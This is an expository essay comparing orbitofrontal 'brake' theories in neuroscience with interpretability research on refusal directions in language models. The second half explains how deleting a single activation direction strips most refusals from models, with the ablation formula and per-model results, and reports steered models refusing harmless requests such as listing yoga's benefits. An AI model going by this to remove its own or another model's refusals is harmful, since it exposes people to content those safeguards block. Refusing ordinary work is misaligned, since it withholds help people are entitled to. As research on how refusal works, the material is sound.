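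The brake theory is the older of the two. *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage* (Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) calls inhibition the "central dogma" about the region. Evidence from undamaged brains counts against it. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, neurons in the primate orbitofrontal cortex respond to the reward value of what the animal senses, not to the movements it makes. A brake on actions would presumably need some signal about those actions.

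The other finding is that the inner part of the region, which many researchers credit with calming the amygdala, becomes less active when people concentrate on a demanding task (Viviani, 2014, *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex*). If it worked by effortful self-control, we would expect it to become more active. Viviani suggests that it influences behaviour through personal preferences. For example, a woman who values her friends doesn't have to fight an urge to insult them, because insulting them doesn't appeal to her.

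### A man who could reason but not choose

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case of a man they called EVR. He was an accountant in his thirties, married with children and active in his church, when surgeons operated on a large tumour that was pressing on both frontal lobes. He lost much of his orbitofrontal cortex and nearby tissue on the inner surface of the lobes in the operation.

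EVR then went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, ignoring his family's warnings, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised. His wife divorced him, and a hasty second marriage also failed. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, because he would go through each one's seating plan, menu and management. Yet his intelligence was well above average, and he answered sensibly when researchers gave him moral dilemmas or asked how people should behave in awkward social situations.

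The business deal and the second marriage look impulsive, as the brake theory predicts. His slowness in choosing a restaurant does not fit the theory, since a man without brakes should choose too quickly. A loss of valuation can explain both. If no option feels better or worse to him than another, a crooked partner does not alarm him, and he has no natural point at which to stop comparing two restaurants.

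Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When an experience ends badly, the body reacts, for instance with a racing heart or a tight stomach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. When a similar choice comes up later, the region brings back the reaction, or the brain's representation of it, so the bad option feels wrong and the person drops it without working out every consequence. In EVR the link was broken, so he could describe the right course of action but felt no pull towards it. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, conclude from the work of Damasio's group that sound reasoning does not guarantee moral behaviour if the emotional processes fail.

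The best-known test of the hypothesis is a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw from four decks. Two bring large wins but even larger losses, and the other two bring small wins and smaller losses. Healthy players gradually move to the decks with small wins and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck. Damasio's group found that patients with ventromedial damage did not develop this sweating response and kept choosing the losing decks.

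Missing bodily feelings are probably not the whole explanation. In the original game, the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. They could evidently learn from losses, and their difficulty was giving up a preference they had already formed.

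### Learning that the rules have changed

Psychologists had been studying that difficulty in animals for decades. In a reversal learning task, an animal might learn that food is under a red cup and never under a blue one. The experimenter then moves the food to the blue cup without warning and counts how often the animal still chooses red. According to *Fronto-temporal white matter connectivity predicts reversal learning errors*, the animal has to respond to the newly rewarded object while suppressing its response to the old one.

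In the classic experiment, by Susan Iversen and Mortimer Mishkin in 1970, monkeys with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes often kept choosing the old object. *Learning to Change* (Kringelbach, 2004) describes the experiment's continuing influence on neuroscience. The errors looked like a failed brake on habit, but a monkey that had not registered the change would make the same errors, because it would still expect food under the red cup.

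The monkey evidence also had a technical flaw. Surgeons had usually removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction, which also destroys nerve fibres that pass through or beneath it. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected the area in macaques with a toxin that can kill nerve cells while leaving those fibres intact. These macaques learned reversals as well as monkeys without lesions and showed normal wariness of a snake. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced the deficit seen in the earlier studies to damage to the passing fibres.

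Eldridge and colleagues have since found that some of the fibres cut during suction removal of the orbitofrontal cortex carry the chemical messenger acetylcholine to the anterior cingulate cortex. Other evidence suggests that switching depends on a wide network. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* reports brain scans of nine healthy macaques before and after reversal training. Grey matter changed at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the neighbouring insula, but also in the cingulate cortex and on the outer side of the frontal lobes.

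Tumours, strokes and penetrating head injuries also damage passing fibres in people. *Methods matter*, a guide to animal lesion techniques for researchers who study people, connects this problem to Phineas Gage and to "acquired sociopathy", a name for the impulsive and callous behaviour that can follow orbitofrontal damage. If researchers drew the wrong conclusion from suction lesions in monkeys, neurologists may have made the same mistake with accidental injuries in people. A patient's disinhibition could come from cut connections between other regions, even if the orbitofrontal cortex never restrained anything.

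### What the region might do instead

Rudebeck's monkeys did have one clear problem, which was that they could not update the value they had learned for an object. They had learned that some objects covered a favourite food and others a less preferred one. The researchers let them eat their fill of the favourite and then offered them the objects. Healthy monkeys switch to the other food, but the monkeys with lesions kept choosing the objects that covered the food they no longer wanted. This is a little like the patients with frontotemporal dementia who went on eating after they said they were full, although those patients had the food itself in front of them.

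Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes two leading theories of the orbitofrontal cortex, and neither treats it as a brake. According to the value theory, the region represents how much each available option is worth. In many recordings, its neurons respond to the size, probability and risk of rewards, which supports this theory. But monkeys without the region can still learn which objects bring food, which is hard to explain if the brain stores the objects' value there.

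According to the task-state theory, the orbitofrontal cortex represents what situation the animal is in and what could follow from it. Barack gives the example of a pedestrian at a crossing, whose possible states include standing on the south pavement, reaching the north pavement and being in hospital. Each action leads from one state to another with some probability. In a reversal task, "red is rewarded" and "blue is rewarded" are two states. An animal that can tell them apart can switch quickly when the rule changes, whereas an animal that treats them as the same has to unlearn the old rule slowly.

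This theory also has problems. It explains failed reversals, but Rudebeck's macaques did not fail at reversal. Barack also reports that monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage performed normally on a task that required them to track a hidden strategy. Some researchers now combine the theories and propose that the region updates the value of each state, which fits the finding that some monkeys could not adjust to being full.

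The most direct challenge to the brake theory is a 2015 review by Thomas Stalnaker, Nisha Cooch and Geoffrey Schoenbaum, *What the orbitofrontal cortex does not do*. It sets out the evidence against each function that researchers had proposed for the region, including inhibition and somatic markers. One experiment is especially hard to reconcile with a general brake. In 2007 Yogita Chudasama and colleagues offered monkeys a choice between a smaller and a larger amount of food, and gave them whichever amount they had *not* reached for. To get the larger amount, a monkey had to resist reaching for it. Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions learned to do this as well as the others.

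The theories explain the same rude behaviour differently. Suppose a man tells a crude joke at dinner, sees the guests stop smiling, and tells another. If he has lost a brake, he knows the second joke is a mistake but cannot stop himself. If he has lost valuation, he sees the guests' reaction, but it doesn't make the second joke seem any less worth telling.

### The case for some inhibition

Defenders of the brake theory have two good replies. First, Rudebeck's result may not hold for every species. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* reports that many studies of rodents and New World monkeys found reversal deficits after lesions that spared passing fibres, although the deficits were often temporary. Second, *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that reducing serotonin in the orbitofrontal cortex also impaired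 reversal learning in marmosets, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to careless surgery.

Brain scans suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex has some role in reversals in humans too. *Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Rolls, Vatansever and colleagues, 2020) found that its right outer part became active when people did not get an expected reward and had to switch. This is weaker support for a brake, because the activity could reflect noticing the missing reward rather than suppressing the old choice.

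The other reply is that reversal learning is the wrong test, because it changes the value of the options and so cannot separate inhibition from valuation. Brockett, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Optogenetic Inhibition of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Disrupts Inhibitory Control during Stop-Change Performance*, used a task in which both responses earn the same reward. A light signalled which of two levers a rat should press for sugar water. On one trial in five, that light went out and the opposite one came on, so the rat had to abandon the movement it was preparing and press the other lever. The researchers had added a light-sensitive protein to the rats' orbitofrontal neurons, and they silenced those neurons with yellow light during about half the trials.

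Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex had no overall effect on the rats' accuracy. It made them less accurate only on stop trials that came straight after an ordinary trial, when the urge to carry on is strongest, and it made their wrong responses faster. A weakened brake would produce both results, and earlier recordings from the same region had led the researchers to expect problems on those trials.

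However, the evidence is fairly thin. The study used only seven rats, and its main analysis treated 35 sessions as separate data points, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A supporter of the task-state theory could also argue that a rat that has just done an ordinary trial expects another, and needs the orbitofrontal cortex to recognise that this one is different. Even if the region does help to stop a movement, it does so within about a second of a stop signal, which is very different from suppressing a wish for forty years.

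### Damage in early life

If the orbitofrontal cortex only enforced rules, a child who lost it should still learn the rules and then break them. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old, one by a road accident and the other by the removal of a tumour. Both had grown up in stable families with well-behaved siblings, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, focusing mainly on avoiding punishment.

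Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, describe a more detailed example, a boy known as B.W. whose left ventromedial prefrontal cortex had formed partly abnormally before birth. He developed normally until his seizures began at age four, and from age six he stole, lied and flew into rages. His parents said he would be punished for something and do it again the next day. None of his five siblings behaved like this.

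At 13, B.W. performed normally on the Stroop test, which requires naming the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. So he could hold back an automatic response, at least in a clinic. But on the gambling task he showed no sign of learning which decks were bad. He knew that hurting someone is worse than breaking a convention, but his reasons for behaving well were mostly about what would happen to him, such as getting detention for breaking a swing.

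Some of B.W.'s worst behaviour was also planned. He persuaded friends to steal money from their parents for him. When his father restrained him one night to protect a sibling, B.W. waited until the next day, crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. A failing brake doesn't explain an attack a day after the struggle, though it could have explained a blow during it.

It is hard to attribute B.W.'s social problems to damage in one region, because he also had epilepsy, took several drugs, and had abnormal cells in his left amygdala and the nearby temporal cortex, which surgeons found in a later operation. Boes and colleagues doubt that these cells were the main cause, because the cells are common in patients who have this kind of epilepsy surgery, while such severe social problems are uncommon. Two adults who acquired similar left-sided damage later in life had mild social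 problems or none. This suggests that the age at which the damage occurs matters, although neither adult was known to have the abnormal temporal tissue.

These cases are better evidence for lost guidance than for release. EVR learned how to behave while his brain was intact and could still explain it after the damage. The children seem never to have fully learned it, so the region probably helps to build a person's moral understanding as well as to apply it. The brake theory could explain this if a child who cannot stop himself gets little practice at behaving well, but that fits badly with B.W.'s normal Stroop result and his patience with the wrench.

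### Lesions followed by crime and aggression

A single case may not be typical, so researchers have also pooled published cases using lesion network mapping, as Scarpazza's team did for acquired paedophilia. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), Ryan Darby and colleagues mapped 17 lesions in people whose criminal behaviour began after the damage. The lesions were in different places, but all were connected to the same network. This network included regions that other studies link to morality, value-based decisions and understanding other people's minds, but not the regions they link to cognitive control, the deliberate control of one's own thoughts and actions. The team found the same pattern in 23 further cases in which it was less certain that the lesion came before the crime.

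The control regions did not appear in the network, which counts against the idea that crime after brain damage is mainly a failure of self-control. But the method uses scans of healthy people at rest, which do not show what any region is doing. In *The origins of evil*, Dugré and Potvin (2022) therefore re-analysed the 17 lesions with data from 143 studies in which people with antisocial behaviour had performed tasks in a scanner. The lesions were associated mainly with processing emotion, emotional faces and reward. This also suggests guidance rather than braking, but the agreement between patients was weak, as no region appeared in the maps of more than five of the 17, even with a lenient statistical threshold.

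Dugré and Potvin also found that reports of antisocial behaviour came an average of nine years after the lesion, which is hard to explain on the release account. Some patients were injured as children, when they were too young to commit a crime, and some early offences probably went unrecorded. Even so, an urge held back only by a brake should not usually take years to appear once the brake is gone.

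A newer study, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about self-control. It collected 61 lesions that were followed by new aggression, anger or irritability, and a computer sorted them into two clusters by their connections.

| | Anterior cingulate cluster | Ventromedial cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 14 | 47 |
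| Patients with a recorded crime | 5 (36%) | 25 (53%) |
| Other symptom with the most similar lesion network | Akinetic mutism (awake, but hardly moving or speaking) | Confabulation (false memories told without meaning to deceive) |
| Matching network in bvFTD | Apathy | Disinhibition |
| Proposed cause of the aggression | Disturbed motivation | Weakened inhibition |

The smaller cluster's network closely resembles that of patients who barely act, which is a problem for any theory in which aggression is simply released from control. Miller and colleagues think the two conditions disrupt the network in different ways, and suggest that the aggressive patients have lost the normal regulation of their motivation. Their explanation is closer to the new-disturbance account than to the release account.

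The larger cluster is better evidence for a brake. Its network resembled the one that Darby and colleagues had found for crime, and Miller and colleagues interpret it as a system for self-control. The two teams disagree about whether self-control is what the networks have in common, even though Darby co-wrote both papers. The samples are not independent, because 29 of the 61 patients had also been in the crime study. The maps can't settle the disagreement because they show only which regions are connected to the lesions, and researchers have to decide from other studies what those regions do.

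The patients' behaviour doesn't settle it either. Two raters who didn't know which cluster each patient belonged to read the case descriptions and found no clear difference between the clusters in impulsiveness, remorse or irritability. For 11 patients, the reports recorded a violent crime but didn't describe their behaviour. Most of the others seem to have reacted to something rather than planned an attack, but the reports described behaviour before the injury too unevenly to show how many of these people had been holding back anger.

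### The howling radio

In a 1961 essay, *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*, the psychologist Richard Gregory complained that when neurologists removed a piece of brain and saw a new behaviour, they concluded that the piece had been suppressing it. He thought this reasoning was faulty because a radio may start to howl when someone removes one of its parts, and it would be silly to conclude that the part was a howl suppressor.

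Gregory explains in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 recording, that removing a part leaves a different machine, in which each remaining part works under new conditions. Removing a part from a radio, for example, may let some of the amplifier's output leak back into its input and be amplified again and again until it becomes a howl. The howl comes from the surviving parts, as Jackson's theory requires, but the intact radio had no howl for anything to hold back.

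The argument is right that a behaviour appearing after damage doesn't prove that the damaged part was suppressing it, but it doesn't show that suppression never happens. If someone removes the muting circuit from a radio that is playing a programme on mute, the programme comes out of the speaker in mid-sentence, because the circuit was suppressing it. Some parts of the brain also suppress behaviour, as the infant reflexes that return after frontal damage show. The problem is to tell whether the damage released a behaviour that was being suppressed or produced a new one, like a damaged radio's howl.

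The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz defended lesion studies against Gregory later in the 1960s. A single lesion and a single symptom prove little, but researchers can compare lesions in several places and test each animal on several tasks. If damage in one place impairs one task but not another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse, the two tasks must depend on at least partly separate processes. *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions* (Teuber, 1972) reviews a good example. Monkeys with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes have trouble remembering for a few seconds where food is hidden, while monkeys with damage lower down have trouble with reversals.

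This is a good defence of lesion studies, but not of the brake theory. A comparison of this kind can show that two functions are separate and roughly which part of the brain each one depends on, but not that either function is suppression. Teuber himself thought that researchers had made good progress on where frontal symptoms come from and much less on what they mean. He also noted that patients with seemingly identical frontal injuries could differ greatly, from overactive and impulsive to apathetic.

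### Four tests for suppression

The difference between the howl and the muted programme suggests what a neurologist would need to show before concluding that damage had released something.

1. The disposition existed before the damage.
2. Something was opposing it when the damage came.
3. Comparable damage elsewhere does not produce the behaviour.
4. The behaviour is organised, rather than part of a general disorder.

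The muted programme passes all four tests. The programme was already running through the circuits, the mute was on, removing some other part would have produced silence or crackling, and what came out was speech. The howl fails the first two tests because it did not exist before a part was removed. It also fails the third because, as Gregory noted, removing any of several parts can cause it.

The grasp reflex meets the tests nearly as well as the muted programme does. It is present in infancy, and some adult patients can visibly hold it back. It returns as a coordinated grip rather than a twitch, and more often after damage to one part of the frontal lobes than to another. A behaviour could fail the third test and still have been held back by a brake, because a brake may have several parts in different places. But if damage almost anywhere produces the behaviour, any one of those places is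 less likely to have been a brake.

The fourth test is the weakest. Organised behaviour shows that the brain can still produce it, but not that the patient had been suppressing it. A person can use old skills to satisfy a new craving, as did the woman with dementia who took plastic bags to the shops to fill with stolen goods.

The second test is the hardest to pass and the most informative, since almost everyone passes the first for ordinary drives. The evidence could be a diary, an old confession to a friend, or a habit of avoiding temptation, such as never keeping alcohol in the house. Most published cases, including that of the Virginia teacher with the tumour, contain no such evidence. The first two tests don't apply to B.W., because he always had the malformation.

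Neurologists can rarely examine a patient before the injury, but researchers who edit a language model can test it with and without the edit.

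## What is lost when a refusal direction is removed from a language model?

In many language models, deleting one small part of the internal activity stops most refusals. To judge whether this is like releasing a brake, we need to know what the deletion removes, and we can work out part of that from the arithmetic.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it holds a list of numbers called an activation, which a series of layers updates. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the list has 4,096 numbers. The activation after the last layer determines which token the model is likely to write next.

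A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. To find a refusal direction, they average the activations for many requests that the model refuses, then subtract the average for many that it answers. This cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, but keeps any average difference between them, whether or not it has anything to do with refusing.

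### A two-number example

Directional ablation deletes the part of an activation that lies along one chosen direction. If x is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to have length one, the new activation is

x' = x − r(r·x)

r·x is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives how far x extends along r. Subtracting that much of r from x leaves nothing along r.

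Suppose an activation had only two numbers and r = (0, 1). A request the model refuses produces (3, 4), and one it answers produces (3, 0). For the first, r·x is 0×3 + 1×4 = 4, so the edit subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). For the second, r·x is 0 and nothing changes. Both activations are now (3, 0), so the later layers process the two requests identically.

The edit removes the model's distinction between harmless requests and requests to refuse, but it adds no push towards harmful answers. A push would add a vector. For example, adding (0, 4) to the harmless request's (3, 0) gives (3, 4), which makes it look like a request to refuse.

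This is true of the edit itself, but the edit also changes the input to later layers, which may respond in new ways, like the surviving parts of Gregory's radio. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that deleting the refusal direction at only one layer of OLMo-3 reversed the model's decision on half of 100 harmful requests. The model answered 17 requests it had previously refused and refused 33 it had previously answered. Deleting random directions reversed no decisions.

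### Thirteen models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the original finding, from 13 chat models in five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting one direction throughout each model largely ended these refusals. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the share of replies containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent.

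Some replies were safe without being refusals. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one edited model explained that there is none and gave evidence that the Earth is round. The model no longer refused, but it still didn't say whatever the user wanted.

Adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful", and it called a list of verbs illegal and unethical. These reasons are absurd, which suggests that a model can produce a reason to fit a refusal that had another cause.

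The edited Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one, so the deletion did not work by blocking those words. Its answers to ordinary requests were often identical to the unedited model's. The deletion removed the link between detecting a certain kind of request and declining it.

In some models, the refusal direction was not the only thing preventing harmful answers. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of test requests, but only 23 per cent when the developers' standing instructions to avoid harmful content came before the request. Edited Qwen models answered about as often either way. Arditi and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for larger models or for leading companies' proprietary models.

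### Harm or refusal?

A "refusal direction" might represent harm rather than refusal. Most requests that a model refuses are harmful, so a direction computed as a difference of averages mixes refusal with harm. Arditi and colleagues leave open what their directions mean.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where harmfulness and refusal don't match, such as harmless requests that a model refuses. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations just before the reply grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. This let them extract a direction for harm separate from the one for refusal.

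To test the difference, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction usually did not. They conclude that pushing along the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

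The first result is good evidence for a separate harm direction. The second is weaker evidence, because a push towards refusing might favour the word "No" regardless of what the model had judged. A reader questioned whether a "No" was a refusal, and Zhao's team replied that the refusal direction might work at a shallow level, by prompting words that express refusal in the context.

In one study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

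### Several directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. It examined eleven kinds of refusal in three models. Some concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were too vague, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a person.

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so these directions are different but clearly related.

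Adding almost any of the eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One produced moral disapproval, another brief confusion, and another reminders that the model is not human. Deletion was more selective. Deleting the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the vague or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core shared by all the kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to one or a few kinds.

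Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the wording of refusals while preserving most of the refusals. They asked Gemma 2 9B questions about itself that it already declined to answer, such as "What is your system prompt?" Adding a direction for harmful content raised the rate of words like "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time. Random directions did not raise the rate. The experiment used only ten prompts at each steering strength, but all ten showed the effect at the highest strength.

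The same study includes the kind of comparison Weiskrantz recommended for brain lesions. Deleting features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent but left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Deleting features linked to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35 per cent, but refusals of harmful requests only to 95 per cent. The two kinds of refusal therefore depend on partly separate processes. However, the fall to 35 per cent overstates the loss, because the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive replies and seldom disclosed anything.

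In at least one model, removing a single direction is not enough to turn most refusals into coherent answers. Reblitz-Richardson tried several directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. Deleting one turned only 4 per cent of refusals into coherent answers. Deleting another stopped 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, which looks more like damage to the model than the release of suppressed answers.

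A refusal direction also involves many parts of the model. In OLMo-3, the strongest attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) supplied less than 12 per cent of the heads' combined contribution to refusal, and 67 heads were needed to reach 80 per cent.

Developers may be able to train models whose refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that left several refusal directions active in the finished model. In each of three models, four to six directions could each produce substantial refusal of harmless requests on their own. So the weakness that Arditi and colleagues found may come from how developers usually train refusal rather than from the nature of language models.

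### Where refusal comes from

If refusal is a brake that post-training added, it should be weak or absent in the pretrained model. Ai2 has published versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training, so this prediction can be checked. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested a series of these versions on 60 harmful prompts. The pretrained model seldom refused, and deleting the refusal direction made almost no difference. After the first stage of post-training, the model refused nearly all the prompts and had a working refusal direction. Later stages largely kept that direction.

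Reblitz-Richardson asked whether post-training had built this direction from something older. The pretrained OLMo-3 already had an average difference between harmful and harmless requests, which could have been a precursor, but its cosine with the finished refusal direction was only 0.155. The upper end of the range for comparable random directions was 0.07, so the resemblance is slight. The estimates were very consistent, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The resemblance also did not grow over the last part of pretraining, although the precursor had become stable by then.

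The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, largely formed early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson measured it by comparing activations for moral and neutral text, drawn from short stories, fables and statements about everyday conduct. Early in pretraining, its cosine similarity with its final pretrained direction was already 0.869, and this rose to 0.999. The first stage of post-training then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages hardly changed it.

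The paper's comparison of 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the contrast, because the first figure describes change within pretraining and the second describes change across post-training. Across post-training, the figure for the moral representation is 0.757. The gap between 0.757 and 0.155 is still large, and it supports the view that OLMo-3 acquired most of its moral representation in pretraining and most of its refusal direction afterwards.

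Arditi and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about refusal. They looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding pretrained models. Harmful requests, but not harmless ones, already activated these directions strongly, so Arditi and colleagues proposed that post-training repurposes an existing representation. Joad and colleagues also cite work in which pretrained models refused a substantial share of harmful requests.

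The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because harmful and harmless requests can differ along the later refusal direction even if most of the difference between them lies along other directions. The models may also have been trained on different text. Text collected from the web after chatbots became popular probably includes some of their refusals, and a model could learn to imitate those in pretraining. Refusal may therefore come mostly from post-training in OLMo-3 and partly from pretraining in other models.

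Deleting the refusal direction removes the exception that training had made for harmful requests, but the edited model still behaves as an assistant when it answers them. It does not return to its pretrained state. Arditi and colleagues point out that a pretrained model doesn't normally follow instructions, and may continue a question with another question. The knowledge in a harmful answer comes largely from pretraining, but the habit of answering what a user asks comes largely from post-training. This fits the modest version of the "mask" picture, in which the material for harmful text survives post-training, but it does not support the idea of a hidden agent with its own aims.

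### Moral judgement after the deletion

Deleting the refusal direction from OLMo-3 apparently did not damage the model's moral understanding, which suggests that refusal does not depend on the whole of that understanding. Reblitz-Richardson found that the deletion lowered the refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests from 0.25 to 0.00. Accuracy on questions of moral judgement fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of about one answer in the 48 scenarios tested. A simple classifier could still separate moral from neutral text perfectly using the model's activations, but this is weak evidence because it could do so at every stage of training.

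The edited OLMo could still make moral judgements but no longer refused requests, a little like the patient EVR, who gave sensible answers about moral dilemmas while managing his own life badly. But the model's moral understanding may never have influenced its refusals much. Before the edit, it complied with 77 per cent of the borderline requests whose moral content it recognised and 73 per cent of the others.

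Reblitz-Richardson then compared three models on a harder set of requests.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.750 | 0.604 |

Deleting the refusal direction eliminated refusals in OLMo-3 and Qwen, and changed moral judgement no more than deleting random directions did. In Llama, it removed only about half of the refusals and clearly damaged moral judgement. Random deletions of the same size left Llama's moral judgement score at about 0.75, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction.

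Another experiment suggests why the models differ. Reblitz-Richardson wrote matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Copying part of the model's internal activity from one request to the other shows which information affects refusal and which affects moral judgement. In OLMo-3, copying a broad set of moral directions reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Copying a single direction for harm did at least as well for refusal, at 33 per cent. OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow cue that a request is harmful and on information outside the moral directions.

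The evidence for this contrast is not yet strong. The refusal results came from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the main difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

In Llama, the same kind of copying reproduced 79 per cent of the effect on judgement and 85 per cent of the effect on refusal, so its refusals seem to use much the same moral information as its judgements. That would explain why deleting the refusal direction harmed moral judgement. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the deletion at half strength, Llama still refused 90 per cent of the harmful requests, but its moral judgement score had already fallen by about eight percentage points.

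## Does removing refusal release anything else the model was holding back?

Deleting the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests. If the direction also holds back other behaviour, the edited model should act differently even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Several studies from 2026 found such differences, but most did not check whether the new behaviour had existed earlier, as it must have if the edit released it.

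### Minds, machines and God

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, deleted the refusal direction from three small assistants, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, and gave them a questionnaire about minds. The models rated, for example, how much a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness, from 0 to 10. Other questions were about whether the model itself was conscious or had a soul, and one was about belief in God. Each model answered every question 100 times with the refusal direction and 100 times without it. The table gives the average rise after the deletion, first when the models wrote out their reasoning and then when they answered directly.

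| Question about | Rise with reasoning | Rise without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model: agency | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| The model: soul | 2.37 | 2.76 |
| The model: consciousness | 2.10 | 2.55 |
| The model: sentience | 1.82 | 2.88 |
| The model: personhood | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Chatbots | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Robots, cars and other technology | 2.13 | 1.79 |
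| Animals | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Belief in God | 2.94 | 0.43 |

The edit had no significant effect on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one test, a shopper picks up a can of soup that has broken glass inside, and the model has to predict whether she will pay for it or report it. She will pay, because she can't see the glass. Accuracy on the three tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points. The tests were too small to rule out a loss of several points on the second one, but the models could clearly reason about people's beliefs without attributing minds to oceans.

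Kim and colleagues write that the deletion "reinstates" the models' claims to have minds. That implies the models made such claims before post-training suppressed them, but the team never gave the pretrained models the questionnaire. They studied only one pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, and only its internal activations. They found one direction that separated refusing from complying and another that separated text affirming a mind from text denying one. In the final layer of the pretrained model, these directions were almost at right angles (97 degrees). In the assistant, the angle was 122 degrees, so the direction for affirming a mind pointed partly away from refusal and towards harmful compliance. The team found no significant shift of this kind for questions about physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability.

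This is good evidence that post-training linked talk of minds to answers an assistant should not give. It does not show how the pretrained model would have rated the ocean, so "reinstates" is an inference.

A survey of 500 people in the United States gives another reason for doubt. Before the edit, the models rated the minds of machines, natural things and animals lower than people did. If the edit had restored a view the models had absorbed from human writing, their ratings should have risen to roughly the human level. Instead they rose above it for everything except animals. This isn't decisive, because the models also learned from fiction, where talking robots are common, so the view they absorbed may attribute more mind to machines than the survey respondents do.

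The result for belief in God is the weakest. With reasoning, belief rose by 6.0 points in the smaller Gemma and 2.8 in Llama, but did not change in the larger Gemma. Without reasoning, it did not change in the smaller Gemma either. An effect that depends this much on the model and the answer format is poor evidence of a suppressed belief.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that the suppression was an accident of training against malicious use. They found the refusal direction using 260 harmful requests, only six of which implied to any degree that an AI had human-like qualities. But the researchers chose these requests, which are not the models' training data. The developers may have trained the assistants directly to deny having feelings, in much the same apologetic style as a refusal.

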